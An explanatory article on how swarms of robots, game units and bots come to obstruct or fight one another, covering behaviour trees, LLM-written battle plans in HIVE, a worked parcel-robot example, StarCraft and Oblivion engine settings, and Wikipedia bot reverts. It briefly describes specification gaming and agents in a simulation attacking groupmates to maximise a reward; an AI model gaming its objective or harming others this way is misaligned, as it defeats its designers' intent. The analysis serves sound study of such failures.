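# Specification gaming and unintended combat in swarm control

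## Behaviour trees, swarms and their specifications

Swarm control means getting many robots or software agents to do something useful together without a controller directing their every move. Designers do this by writing a specification, which may consist of rules, a reward, a prompt or a test, and which may not match what they intended. In several documented cases, agents have blocked, attacked or disabled one another without being told to.

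People often confuse the different explanations for unintended combat in a swarm. One is specification gaming, in which a process that selects behaviour by its score, such as reinforcement learning, finds behaviour that scores well without achieving what the designers wanted. Agents with fixed rules and no score can also fight because of an interaction that nobody foresaw, and sometimes a programmer has made a mistake. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing exactly what the designers wrote and which agent they wrote it for. Behaviour trees are a good place to start because the whole rule for one agent can fit in a small diagram.

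### How a behaviour tree runs

A behaviour tree is a program that controls an agent through a tree of conditions and actions, which the computer re-evaluates at every time step. Game programmers invented the technique for computer-controlled characters, and roboticists adopted it some years later. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020) found 166 papers on it. People write most trees by hand, though machine learning and artificial evolution can produce them too.

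A tick is one evaluation of the tree, from the root down. Every node that receives the tick returns success, failure or running (not finished yet) to the node above it. The end nodes are called leaves. A condition leaf tests something and returns only success or failure. An action leaf does something, such as moving the robot.

The inner nodes decide which leaves get the tick. A sequence node ticks its children from left to right and stops at the first one that reports failure or running, passing that value up; it succeeds only if every child does. A fallback node does the reverse. It stops at the first child that reports success or running, and it fails only when all of them have failed. So a sequence suits steps that depend on each other, and a fallback suits a list of alternatives in order of preference. (A parallel node, which ticks all its children at once, also exists.)

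Take a delivery robot with three leaves:

```
Fallback
|-- Sequence
|   |-- Is the battery below 20%?   (condition)
|   |-- Drive to the charger        (action)
|-- Deliver the parcel              (action)
```

Here are four ticks from its day, not consecutive ones:

| Battery and place | Below 20%? | Drive to the charger | Deliver the parcel | Root reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, on its route | failure | not ticked | running | running |
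| 19%, on its route | success | running | not ticked | running |
| 17%, at the charger | success | success | not ticked | success |
| 20%, at the charger | failure | not ticked | running | running |

In the first row the condition fails, so the sequence fails before reaching "drive to the charger", and the fallback moves on to the delivery. In the second row the condition holds, so the robot heads for the charger. The delivery stops halfway down the corridor without an explicit "interrupt the delivery" instruction, because a leaf acts only when it receives a tick.

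In the fourth row, the battery has climbed back to 20%, so the condition fails again and the robot sets off with a nearly empty battery. It will turn round a few minutes later and, if left alone, shuttle between the charger and the corridor all day. No designer would want this behaviour, which isn't described in any leaf.

The usual fix is to give the tree memory. Most practical tree libraries do this with a blackboard, a shared store of variables that persists from one tick to the next. The robot could write "charging" there when it docks and erase it when the battery reaches 90%, with the condition testing for either a low battery or that note. *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (Serbinowska, Karsai and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the blackboard with a tree of the same shape that does arithmetic. If the stored number is even, the tree halves it; otherwise, it triples it and adds one.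 A stored 6 becomes 3 after the first tick and 10 after the second, although the tree itself does not change. Several agents can also coordinate their trees by sharing one blackboard.

### Why designers like trees, and what a tree leaves out

Before behaviour trees, game programmers mostly used finite state machines, in which each state contains the rules for jumping to other states. With $n$ actions there can be up to $n^2$ jumps, or 400 for twenty actions, and changing one action means checking the others that lead to it. Every part of a behaviour tree has the same interface, receiving a tick and returning one of three values, so a designer can replace a branch without rewriting its neighbours. Given memory, the two structures can produce the same behaviour, so the only advantage of trees is that they are easier to write and change.

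Trees are also easy to read. Ögren and Sprague (2022), in *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems*, show that an operator can find out why a robot is driving towards an object by reading up the branch. The robot needs to be near the object to grip it, and needs to grip it to put it at its goal. Trees are also reactive, because the conditions are checked at every tick. Iovino and colleagues point out that an agent that reconsidered only after finishing its current action would continue that action even if a fire alarm went off.

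What the reader of a tree does not see is most of the world. Ögren and Sprague define a tree as a pair

$$\mathcal{T}_i = (u_i, r_i),$$

where $u_i$ maps the state of the system to a control command and $r_i$ maps it to running, success or failure. While the tree is running, the state then evolves as

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_i(x_t)).$$

The function $f$ describes the physics and is not part of the behaviour tree. With a second robot in the room, the next state depends on both controllers, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u^A(x_t), u^B(x_t))$, but robot A's tree determines only $u^A$.

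Ögren and Sprague treat other agents' actions as events, such as somebody else putting the object where it belongs or moving it further away. Serbinowska and colleagues object that control-theoretic models of this kind place the environment fully under the tree's control, so they cannot represent wind acting on a drone. Their own model lets the environment change unpredictably. A second robot is a bit like wind in this respect, but it has its own tree and responds to what the first robot does.

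The diagram also leaves out the defaults. Suppose another robot has parked on the charger. The leaf "drive to the charger" might keep reporting running, and our robot would wait until its battery died. Or the leaf might report failure, and the fallback would send the robot off to deliver parcels at 17% battery. The diagram is the same in both cases because the difference is in the leaf's code. The diagram also doesn't show what the robot does after the root reports success, as in the third row of the table. Ögren and Sprague leave that to the user, and mention shutting down or idling as options.

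### Swarms and the layers of a specification

A swarm is a group of many agents that act on local information, with no controller directing their every move. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) describes a swarm's useful behaviour as the result of local sensing, coordination rules, assumptions about communication and limits on execution. So there may be no line of code that corresponds to what the group does. Researchers call such group behaviour emergent.

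This puts several steps between what somebody wants and what the machines do. The intended group behaviour exists only in a person's head. It is written down as a group goal, which is then turned into rules for each agent, such as a behaviour tree. The rules select from the actions that the robot or game engine makes available, and the result is conduct that an observer can record. Some of the intention can be lost at each step. In *Compositional Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams with Large Language Models*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe the traditional route for robot teams, in which an expert turns an ordinary-language mission into mathematics, usually an optimisation problem. They write that this "inevitably requires additional assumptions". Those assumptions become part of the specification although the person who wanted the mission never stated them.

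The claim that "the robots were never told to fight" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a layer. A conflict instruction is any rule, reward or prompt that directs an agent to attack, obstruct or defeat another. The behaviour trees may contain such an instruction even if the group goal does not.

### HIVE: from a sentence to two thousand trees

HIVE, a system that lets one person command up to 2,000 units in a strategy game by typing to a large language model, makes the layers unusually easy to inspect. Anne, Syrkis and colleagues built it at the IT University of Copenhagen with armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, which also funded the work (*Harnessing Language for Coordination*, 2024).

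The model writes a plan made of steps. Each step has an objective (reach a position, or eliminate certain enemies) and sorts units into groups, and each group gets a target position and one behaviour tree. The model does not compose the trees. It chooses from five that the researchers made by hand:

- **Long-range attack:** move away from enemies, or attack one if possible, or move towards the target position.
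- **Close-range attack:** attack a random enemy in range; if there is none, move towards the closest enemy in sight; if there is none of those either, move towards the target position.
- **Attack and move:** attack an enemy in range or else move towards the target position, and after arriving there move towards the closest enemy.
- **Move:** follow the shortest path to the target position, with some noise.
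- **Stand:** do nothing.

The first three contain attack actions. A unit that has never received a tree does nothing. If a new step doesn't assign a tree to a unit, the unit keeps the one it had, so an attack tree stays in force until something replaces it.

From then on, each unit makes its own decisions using what it can see within 15 metres and a map of distances to its target. The language model writes one plan per game and has no further role. HIVE therefore fits the definition of a swarm, though with a good deal of central planning at the start. The nodes in its behaviour trees return only success or failure. They do not need a "running" status because every action lasts one game step and the unit re-evaluates its tree at the next step.

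In the paper's opening example, the player asks the model to split the army over all the bridges "to protect them", with archers and close-range units at each. The model's reply gives the number of bridges as ten, although the map has nine, but it correctly divides the army into nine groups of about 39 spearmen and 39 archers. It assigns the spearmen the close-range attack tree. For the archers, its summary gives a behaviour called "attack_static", which is not in the list of behaviours in the paper's appendix. The appendix also includes a full plan that another model, o1-mini, wrote for a nearly identical request. That plan assigns close-range attack to the spearmen and long-range attack to the archers at all nine bridges.

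| Layer | The bridge example in HIVE |
|---|---|
| Intended group behaviour | Keep the enemy out of the camp |
| Written group goal | "Protect" the bridges; the scenario text adds that the player loses if the plan ends with enemies still standing |
| Rules of each agent | Trees that attack |
| Actions available | Do nothing, move, or attack an enemy in range |
| Conduct observed | A battle, which the player's side wins |

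The model therefore turned a request to protect into instructions to attack, but this was not a mistranslation. The scenario was a battle in which 900 enemy spearmen were marching on the camp and, according to the model's instructions, would attack units in sight. Under the same instructions, the model should use the move-only tree only when the player asks it to ignore the enemies, so a player who doesn't mention enemies is in effect asking for units that attack them.

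A subtler problem is that the model receives only a one-line description of each tree. The description of close-range attack is that the unit attacks enemies in close range if there are any and otherwise moves to its target position. This omits the pursuit: the tree, as Anne and colleagues describe it, sends a spearman after the nearest enemy it can see, so a guard with that tree will leave its bridge. In the opening example, the model's explanation to the player is accordingly that the spearmen will engage enemies "that get close". The difference may hardly matter in a battle, but it is the sort of gap to look for wherever one party writes the rules and another picks them from a summary.

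The game's physics also affects the outcome. At every step the game applies the attacks, then the movements, and then pushes apart any units that have collided. No behaviour tree includes this pushing. The designers evidently knew that it matters, since they warn the model that enemies in the way could block a unit that ignores them. Terrain also caused problems. Units inside a forest cannot see out, so in two of the tests the researchers gave the opposing army special behaviour trees that steer its units out of the forest to stop them getting lost.

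Those two tests also show that a tree without an attack action does not prevent combat. The player has 300 spearmen and must bring at least one of them across a bridge that 1,200 enemy units guard. The model is prompted to move the army "while ignoring enemies", and the successful plans printed in the appendix give every unit the move-only tree, a single leaf with no attack action. The guards still attack, because each tree controls only one side's units and an attack action in either side's tree is enough to start a fight.

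Anne and colleagues report no unintended combat, meaning fighting that their specification did not call for. Every scenario has an opposing army with attack trees, and fighting within the player's own army was almost impossible because the attack leaf accepts only enemies as targets. HIVE is useful here because all its layers are written down.

In the paper's main comparison, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, won on 19 of 50 test prompts and GPT-4o won on 12. A preliminary run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, just before publication, won on 26. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are out of date. The paper also reports that changing one word of the prompt could drastically change the plan and its result. This finding may have held up better, but only a new test could confirm that.

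### Language models that write trees for robot teams

HIVE's model chose from a fixed set of options. Later systems let the model arrange the behaviour tree's leaves or write the code behind them, so humans write less of the specification.

Huang and colleagues' system, LAN2CB, turns a mission description into a behaviour tree and then into Python code for the robots. It succeeded in 78% of runs when the model worked from users' own wording, and in 93% when the system first rewrote that wording to fit an expert's template. The difference is a fair measure of how much ordinary requests leave out, such as which robot should take which position. By default, the system's library assigns positions by robot number, but it also offers a method that avoids crossings between the robots' straight-line paths as far as possible. A user who asks for a circle of robots has probably not thought about crossing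 paths, yet the choice of method can determine whether the robots get in each other's way.

A behaviour tree can also change while a robot is running it. In *LLM-HBT* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), when a condition in a robot's tree fails, a language model can extend the tree on the spot. If the robot cannot solve the problem alone, a central allocator chooses another robot and inserts a new, high-priority branch into that robot's tree. Wang and colleagues tested the system on 60 simulated tasks and in a real café, and report that it succeeded more often than the methods they compared it with. However, the tree a robot is running may differ from the one somebody checked earlier.

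In *Coordinated Control of Multiple Construction Machines Using LLM-Generated Behavior Trees*, Tsutsumi, Itsuka and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write one tree per machine, plus a set of flags on a shared blackboard that let each machine account for the others. A dump truck, for example, drives up for loading only when a flag shows that the excavator has returned to its resting pose, and it stops if that flag changes while the truck is moving. In simulated tests on 30 instructions, half of them for a single machine, the method achieved success rates of up to 93% on the coordinated tasks. It also worked with a real excavator and truck. Safety depends on the model including every flag that is needed. A truck's tree without the flag would still work for a truck operating alone, which is presumably why the researchers let a person review the flags before any machine moves.

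Majeed and Majid used small language models, of at most 14 billion parameters, to generate behaviour trees for simulated swarms. They gave the models a closed list of permitted actions. Without extra training or worked examples, their chosen model produced no acceptable tree in 50 attempts. Extra training on some 2,000 pairs of commands and trees raised its success rate to 72%, and adding two worked examples to the prompt raised it to 98%. These figures are weak evidence of what the strongest current models can do.

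"Acceptable" here means that a parser, the program that reads the tree before execution, found correct syntax and only approved actions. This check can't establish whether many robots running those actions in that order will do what the operator wanted, and Majeed and Majid say clearly that passing it does not make a tree correct. The tests also cover little interaction between robots. The benchmark that Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci propose in *BTGenBot-2* (2026) runs the generated trees in a simulator, but its 52 tasks fall under navigation and manipulation, with no separate category for interaction between robots. Majeed and Majid scored their trees on whether the parser accepted them and how closely they resembled a reference tree. They list running the trees and scoring the swarm on its task as future work.

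## How a tree with no attack instruction can start a fight

A parser can check that a behaviour tree contains only approved actions, and the tree below would pass. None of its leaves refers to another robot, but two robots running it would crack each other's casings within ten seconds of meeting. The robots are hypothetical, and the numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Two robots and one parcel

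Both robots run the same fallback:

```
Fallback
|-- Sequence
|   |-- Non-parcel object within 10 cm ahead?   (condition)
|   |-- Push it                                 (action)
|-- Sequence
|   |-- Not carrying, and a parcel in reach?    (condition)
|   |-- Take it                                 (action)
|-- Sequence
|   |-- Carrying?                               (condition)
|   |-- Go to the depot                         (action)
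|-- Sequence
|   |-- Parcel in sight?                        (condition)
|   |-- Drive to it                             (action)
|-- Wander                                      (action)
```

In the code of the leaves, an "object" is anything the front sensor detects, apart from parcels and the walls on the robot's map. The push leaf presses against the object with a force of 4 newtons, roughly the weight of a tin of soup. If the object doesn't budge, the leaf returns "running" and presses 20% harder at the next tick, so the robot can shift heavy boxes without ramming light ones. The gripper can reach a parcel across a gap of 10 cm. The casings break at 10 newtons. Each robot ticks its tree once a second and covers 10 cm per tick.

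There is one parcel in the building. Robot A has it on an open tray and is driving to the depot along a corridor too narrow for two robots to pass. Robot B has just entered from the depot end with an empty tray. Its camera detects the parcel on A's tray, so the condition "parcel in sight" is true and B drives towards it.

| Tick | Gap | A (carrying) | B (empty) | Force of each push | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
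| 1 | 50 cm | go to the depot | drive to the parcel | none | gap closes |
| 2 | 30 cm | go to the depot | drive to the parcel | none | gap closes |
| 3 | 10 cm | push | push | 4 N | they touch and stop |
| 4 | 0 | push | push | 4.8 N | neither moves |
| 5 | 0 | push | push | 5.76 N | neither moves |
| 6 | 0 | push | push | 6.91 N | neither moves |
| 7 | 0 | push | push | 8.29 N | neither moves |
| 8 | 0 | push | push | 9.95 N | neither moves |
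| 9 | 0 | push | push | 11.9 N | both casings crack |

At tick 3, the robots come within 10 cm of each other. Neither is a parcel, so each robot's push rule applies to the other. That rule comes first in the fallback, so nothing below it receives a tick. A stops delivering, and B doesn't take the parcel, although its gripper could now reach it. The pushes are equal and opposite, so neither robot moves, and each push leaf does what it would do with a heavy box.

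The force of push number $n$ is

$$F_n = 4 \times 1.2^{\,n-1},$$

which passes 10 N once $n$ exceeds about 6.03. The sixth push therefore falls just short and the seventh does the damage. It damages both robots, because each presses on the other as hard as the other presses on it. Nothing in the tree ends the exchange there. The object is still within 10 cm, so the eighth push follows at 14.3 N.

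In a building with one robot, the leaf "push whatever is in the way, harder each time" only moves boxes. Whether it becomes an attack depends on what is in front of the robot, which the designer did not specify, so the leaf is not itself an attack instruction, even though it can read like one. The robots also have no score to maximise, so an optimiser can't have caused the fight.

### Swapping two rules

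A designer who saw this might decide that pushing has too high a priority and put the take rule above it. Now the robots behave differently from the moment they meet:

| Tick after meeting | A | B | Parcel ends up on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | push at 4 N | take the parcel | B's tray |
| 2 | take the parcel | push at 4 N | A's tray |
| 3 | push at 4 N | take the parcel | B's tray |
| 4 | take the parcel | push at 4 N | A's tray |

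Whichever robot has an empty tray takes the parcel within reach, because the condition for taking a parcel doesn't check whose tray it is on. The robot that has the parcel can't take another, so its tick goes to the push rule. The push doesn't move the other robot, which locks its wheels while its gripper is working. "Go to the depot" is below both rules and never receives a tick, so the parcel goes back and forth until a battery runs out.

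The casings survive if the push leaf starts again from 4 N whenever it has missed a tick, because each robot pushes only every other tick and the force never builds up. If the leaf instead keeps the last force in the robot's memory until an object moves, A reaches its seventh push on the thirteenth tick and the casings crack.

Some behaviour trees can reorder their own branches. Iovino and colleagues describe a fallback that sorts its children by a utility value that each one returns, and another that records how often each leaf succeeds and reorders the children accordingly. Ranking by success might not help here. After a few weeks of moving boxes, the push leaf would have a very high success rate, and the shoving wouldn't lower it, because during the fight the leaf returns only "running", never "failure".

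### Four ingredients, changed one at a time

The fight in the corridor needs an action that can do harm, a condition that doesn't distinguish robots from objects, goals that the robots cannot both meet, and repetition. Each is ordinary in a delivery robot. We can see more clearly what each contributes by going back to the original tree, with the push rule at the top, and changing one at a time.

Whether the robots meet depends partly on their goals. If a second parcel is in a room off B's end of the corridor, closer to B than A's parcel is, B turns aside to fetch it. A leaves the corridor and delivers its own parcel before B comes back, so they never meet. But the trees are as dangerous as before, and the robots may still meet when parcels are scarce.

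In HIVE, the strategy game from the previous section, even units whose trees include attack actions fight only if they meet the enemy. Anne and colleagues varied the size of the armies and found that many games played with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's plans ended in a tie. The plans left gaps in the front line, so some units missed the enemy, and the two sides ended up waiting in different places.

Limiting the push to 8 N leaves the first four pushes unchanged and reduces the fifth from 8.29 N to 8 N. Every later push is also 8 N. The casings hold, which saves the cost of replacing them, but the robots shove each other for the rest of the day and the parcel still isn't delivered. An observer looking only for broken robots would miss this problem.

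If the push leaf gives up after three attempts and reports failure for as long as the object stays put, the pushing stops at 5.76 N. The fallback then moves on to the take rule, and B takes the parcel from A's tray because it is in reach. On the next tick, A's tray is empty, so A takes the parcel back. The designer has replaced the shoving with the tug-of-war over the parcel without moving any rules.

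If the robots can tell each other from objects, a rule at the top of the tree can make a robot wait whenever another robot is within 10 cm ahead. This stops the pushing, but A and B then wait for each other forever. Engineers call this a deadlock, and it is a common side effect of safety rules.

HIVE's leaves distinguish between allies and enemies. According to Anne and colleagues, the available conditions refer to "an ally or enemy of a given type", and units can move towards either. The parcel robots' sensor, by contrast, has only two categories, parcels and everything else.

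A better rule makes the robots do different things. When two robots meet, a robot without a parcel backs out of the corridor and stands aside, while a robot with a parcel waits for the way to clear. In our corridor, B has no parcel, so it backs out and A delivers the parcel. B has to remember that it is backing out, or it would drive at the parcel again as soon as the gap exceeded 10 cm.

Now suppose the building has a depot at each end, and each robot is carrying a parcel to the far one. Neither robot is empty, so neither backs out, and they again wait forever. The yielding rule worked before only because one robot was empty and the other was not. Two robots with the same tree, no randomness and mirror-image surroundings will always make mirror-image moves. No rule of this kind can therefore resolve a deadlock that requires one robot to go forward and the other to go back.

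### A test with one robot and some boxes

Suppose the designer tests the original tree before anyone buys a second robot. The test uses one robot, one parcel and a corridor with boxes in it. One box slides at 3 N, so the first push moves it. Another needs 5 N and moves on the third push. The heaviest needs 9 N and moves on the sixth push, at 9.95 N, which is below the breaking point. The robot clears a path, finds the parcel and delivers it.

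This looks like a thorough test. All five actions run, and every condition is true at some ticks and false at others. A reader comparing the tree with the results would see each leaf do what its label describes.

The test misses the fault because a box resists with a fixed force. If a box needs a force $R$ to slide, the robot moves it on the first push where $F_n > R$, and the sequence ends. Another robot running the same tree resists push $n$ with the same force $F_n$, so the resistance also grows by 20% each time and the pushes never exceed it. In terms of the earlier equation for two robots, the test covered many states but left out the second robot's controller, $u^B$.

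Adding a second robot to the test is not enough if that robot is switched off, because its wheels roll freely and it behaves like another light box. If a tester happened to wedge a box in a doorway, the robot would crack its own casing on the seventh push, revealing the missing force limit. But the tester would still not learn that robots can take parcels from each other's trays, since only robots have trays.

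### Units that fight by default

The parcel robots' push rule is visible in the tree. In some games, however, an engine setting that the person writing the controllers wouldn't normally look at can start a fight.

The best-documented example comes from StarCraft II, a strategy game that researchers use to test machine learning. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) sets up small battles in which each unit on one side has its own learning controller. At each step, a controller can move its unit in one of four directions, attack a particular enemy in range, or stop. Healing units heal instead of attacking. Going by this list of actions, a unit should attack only when its controller chooses to.

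In the game engine, an idle unit that comes under attack automatically strikes back. Samvelyan and colleagues wanted the controllers to discover tactics for themselves, so they had to switch this off, along with automatic attacks on nearby enemies. They copied the game's unit types and, in the copies, changed "Default Acquire Level" from "Offensive" to "Passive" and "Response" from "Acquire" to "No Response". They changed only the units on the learning side.

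If the defaults work as described, two idle units from opposing sides would start fighting without orders when placed close enough together. The paper doesn't report that experiment, but it does show that the researchers expected the defaults to matter. Without the change, a controller could have picked "stop" and presumably still collected a reward for the damage its unit did.

The researchers wanted battles, and their standard reward gives points for damage, kills and victory, so the combat was intended overall. But the engine added fighting that the controllers had not chosen.

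The enemy side had a different kind of hidden instruction. Samvelyan and colleagues write that the game's built-in AI, set to "very difficult", controls the enemy army and orders it to attack at the start of each battle. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a simpler version of the benchmark, questions this because the enemy units behaved so simply, and it describes a test. The researchers had the learning side act at random in three of the battles and kept the random seed fixed while they changed the AI's difficulty level. They then removed the AI opponent, so that no player controlled the enemy units. The units behaved in exactly the same way, and the rewards were the same.

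The order to attack was in the map files. Each file contains a hand-placed script that tells the enemy units to advance on a point, usually where the other side starts, and attack whatever they meet. The units keep that one command for the whole battle. The team tried only three battles, but its claim to be "reasonably certain" that the built-in AI never gives the units orders seems about right, because the test was simple and decisive.

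The army had no player, but it attacked its opponents because it was following a conflict instruction in a file. The benchmark's designers seem not to have had that file in mind when they described the enemy, and an observer could have concluded that the fighting was spontaneous. Reading the controllers is therefore not enough when investigating a fight between machines, because the maps and the engine's settings are also part of the specification.

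The parcel robots have neither an attack action nor a reward. When agents have both, the source of fighting within a group can be more obvious. *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022) describes a simulation in which agents choose actions that satisfy needs such as food, certainty and competence. Early in each run, some agents attacked members of their own group. Nobody had ordered them to, but the researchers had made a successful attack the largest source of competence, and those agents' other needs were already satisfied, so attacking a neighbour was the best action left. Many agents then had injuries to heal, after which they turned to social actions and violence became rare.

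### Characters in Oblivion

The most famous stories of game characters fighting unprompted come from The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion, a role-playing game that Bethesda released in 2006. Its Radiant AI system responds to scarce resources, each character's needs and the player's actions. According to GamesBeat's *Dimming the Radiant AI in Oblivion*, the system gives every character a simple personality made of numerical values, and degrees of liking or dislike for the player and other characters.

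The same article repeats an account by Emil Pagliarulo, one of the game's designers, that the developers had to tone down the characters' behavior. In his best-known example, a quest sends the player to a merchant who sells skooma, an illegal drug in the game. During testing, the merchant would already be dead when the player arrived, because addicts without money had killed him for the drug.

This is much like the parcel example. One character has something that others want, and killing is an available action. According to Pagliarulo, nobody had planned the merchant's death. But his account is a developer's anecdote that doesn't include the addicts' settings or a record of what they did, so we can't tell which rule led to the killing.

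Documentation for the Construction Set, the game's editing tool, does show how fights can arise in general. Oblivion ConstructionSet Wiki's *AI Button* explains that each character has an aggression value and attacks anyone towards whom its disposition is lower than that value. For example, a baker with an aggression of 50 and a disposition of 40 towards the blacksmith will attack the blacksmith, although no designer wrote that instruction. Oblivion ConstructionSet Wiki's *Aggression* adds that characters with a value of 5 or less fight only in defence, so two such characters shouldn't start a fight with each other.

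Strictly speaking, the aggression rule is a conflict instruction, because it directs characters to attack. It is written once, in the engine, and applies to every character. The person who sets a character's numbers may be thinking about bandits and may not notice how the same number affects the character's behavior in a bakery.

Another setting, called responsibility, is a closer example of a harmless instruction going wrong. According to Oblivion ConstructionSet Wiki's *Responsibility*, a character with a value below 30 will commit crimes. The wiki gives the example of a character that is instructed to eat and steals food to do so. Like "take the parcel", "eat" is not a conflict instruction, but whether it leads to a theft depends on a number stored elsewhere.

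The same setting determines whether a character reports crimes, and it applies to animals too. A horse with a responsibility value will report its own theft if it saw the player mount it. If the horse belonged to a guild, attacking it can also get the player thrown out of that guild. This is the same problem as with the parcel robots' sensors, because the rule covers anything with a responsibility value and doesn't check whether it is a person.

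These settings may explain the skooma merchant's death, since low responsibility permits theft and high aggression permits violence, but Pagliarulo's account doesn't connect the theft to the killing. Some of the violence in these games was evidently the designers' idea rather than an accident. FRVR's *Elder Scrolls designer explains that Radiant AI is an enormous investment* reports on an interview with Bruce Nesmith, another Bethesda designer, about plans to expand the system for the next game, Skyrim. The creative director, Todd Howard, responded to the early proposals by asking, "Do you have any ideas that don't involve murder".

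There seems to be no documented case of machines or game characters fighting while running a published behaviour tree with no attack action. HIVE's trees are published, but its battles come from attack leaves. The shooter game that Iovino and colleagues use to introduce behaviour trees has leaves called "Fire arrow at player" and "Swing sword at player". StarCraft II and Oblivion have fights that no individual controller or character was told to start, but the relevant rules are in the engine, a map file or a table of numbers. The parcel example proves that a tree alone can produce such a fight, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

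## When interference between machines counts as combat

In the parcel example, the cracked casings prove that the robots fought. Most real cases are more debatable. Reporters have written about Wikipedia's editing programs fighting and robotaxis honking at each other through the night, but it takes some research to find out what the machines did to one another.

Interference here means that one agent's actions make another's task slower or impossible, whatever the cause. Combat is the narrower case in which two or more agents repeatedly act against each other in ways that reduce each other's ability to act. Neither anger nor intention is required, for reasons that some imaginary vehicles from 1984 illustrate.

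### Braitenberg's vehicles

Valentino Braitenberg, an Italian cyberneticist, described fourteen vehicles as a thought experiment in *Vehicles: Experiments in Synthetic Psychology* (1984). One of the simple early vehicles has two light sensors at the front, two motors that each drive a wheel, and a wire from each sensor to a motor. The more light falls on a sensor, the faster the motor wired to it turns.

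The wires can run straight back or cross over. Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 3 and the right sensor reads 2, and let each wheel turn at the speed of the reading it receives:

| Wiring | Left wheel | Right wheel | What the vehicle does | Braitenberg's word for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 3 | 2 | Turns right, away from the lamp, and slows down as the light fades | Coward |
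| Crossed | 2 | 3 | Turns left, towards the lamp, and speeds up until it hits it | Aggressive |

No part of Braitenberg's cowardly or aggressive vehicle corresponds to cowardice or aggression, and swapping two wires turns one vehicle into the other. Braitenberg argued more broadly that building such a machine is much easier than working out its mechanism by watching it, and that people who only watch tend to overestimate its complexity.

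"Aggressive" is an observer's word, but the collision with the lamp happens whatever anybody calls it, so fighting does not exist only in the observer's description. If two crossed vehicles, each with a lamp fixed to its front, face each other in a dark room, each steers towards the other's lamp and speeds up as the gap closes. After they hit, the light is at its strongest, so both motors keep pushing and each vehicle pins the other in place. This is combat by the definition above, though the wiring is the same as before. A crossed vehicle that rams a lamp on a post isn't in combat, because the post does nothing to the vehicle in return.

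Combat is therefore a relation between machines, which an observer can check without guessing at motives. Deciding what reduces another machine's "ability to act" is harder, and it helps to define accidents, obstruction and escalation as well. An accident does harm without any continuing exchange. Obstruction blocks or undoes another agent's work but leaves that agent able to carry on, and it can be mutual and last for years. In an escalation, each response is larger than the last, whether or not it hurts anyone. Escalation can accompany obstruction or combat, as it did with the parcel robots' pushing.

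### How often Wikipedia's bots revert each other

Researchers have mostly tested these distinctions on Wikipedia because it records every edit. Its bots are scripts that do repetitive work such as checking spelling, undoing vandalism and maintaining links. When a human or bot restores an earlier version of a page, undoing the edit that came after it, Wikipedians call this a revert.

In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) used reverts to measure disagreement on Wikipedia. They studied roughly the first ten years of edits to 13 language editions, starting in 2001. To find reverts, they computed a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, for every version of every article. A repeated hash meant that an edit had restored an old version. They also identified 1,549 bots and linked each to its human owner.

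Over the period, bots on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while humans reverted other humans about three times each. The average for bots was 185 on the Portuguese edition and 24 on the German one. Tsvetkova and colleagues point out that bots make far more edits than people, so these totals don't mean that bots fight more. On the English Wikipedia, reverts between bots made up about 0.2% of edits, compared with about 8% for reverts between humans.

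The stronger evidence for fighting was that reverts went both ways. Among pairs of English bots with any reverts between them, 46% had reverted each other, compared with 9% of human pairs. The share was 60% for Arabic bots. Reverts between the same two bots typically came about a month apart, so an exchange could last for years.

Tsvetkova and colleagues also sorted the longer exchanges into four groups by speed, balance and how often the direction changed. In Japanese, 67% of bot exchanges fell into the two more balanced groups, compared with 35% of human ones. The gap in English was smaller, at 52% compared with 42%, and the most balanced group was larger among humans than among bots. One of their checks indicated that the data did not cluster well, and they present the groups as a convenience for comparison, which seems appropriate.

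"Even Good Bots Fight: The Case of Wikipedia" concluded that benevolent bots "may end up in continuous disagreement", probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate. Most of the disagreement involved bots that maintained links between Wikipedia's language editions. The paper suggests that this disagreement had ended by the time of writing, because Wikidata, a central database, began to supply those links in 2013.

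### What the reverts were for

Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the analysis in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Both had edited Wikipedia for over ten years, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it. This gave them a stake in the site's reputation, but it also let them read the records as a Wikipedian would.

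In March 2013, a program called Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots to the English Wikipedia in under three weeks. It was removing old language links that Wikidata had made redundant. Addbot's owner had asked for permission to do this, and Wikipedia's committee for approving bots had discussed and approved the request. If reverts were counted as attacks, this would be the largest bot attack in the site's history.

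The data cover seven language editions up to the end of 2016 and contain 924,945 reverts between bots, 561,936 of them on articles. Of the reverts on articles, 93.9% were not followed by a revert from the other bot on the same page. Another 4.5% belonged to exchanges with a single reply, and about 1.5% to longer ones. The median revert undid an edit that was 62 days old.

These figures are compatible with the 46% above because Tsvetkova and colleagues counted pairs of bots, while Geiger and Halfaker counted reverts page by page. Suppose two bots tidy links on 100 pages. Bot A happens to edit last on 50 of them, undoing bot B's edit, and B edits last on the other 50, undoing A's. Each page has only one revert, so all 100 reverts are unanswered. But the pair counts as reciprocal because each bot has reverted the other. The later period also matters, because one-way clean-ups like Addbot's add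 unanswered reverts.

The page-by-page count is the better test for combat, because a bot normally responds to another bot's edit on the same page. The test is imperfect, since two bots with opposing rules that each swept the encyclopedia once would conflict everywhere without responding to each other's edits. So Geiger and Halfaker also looked at what the bots were doing, and found that 95.8% of the reverts on articles came from two kinds of link maintenance: updating links between languages and fixing double redirects.

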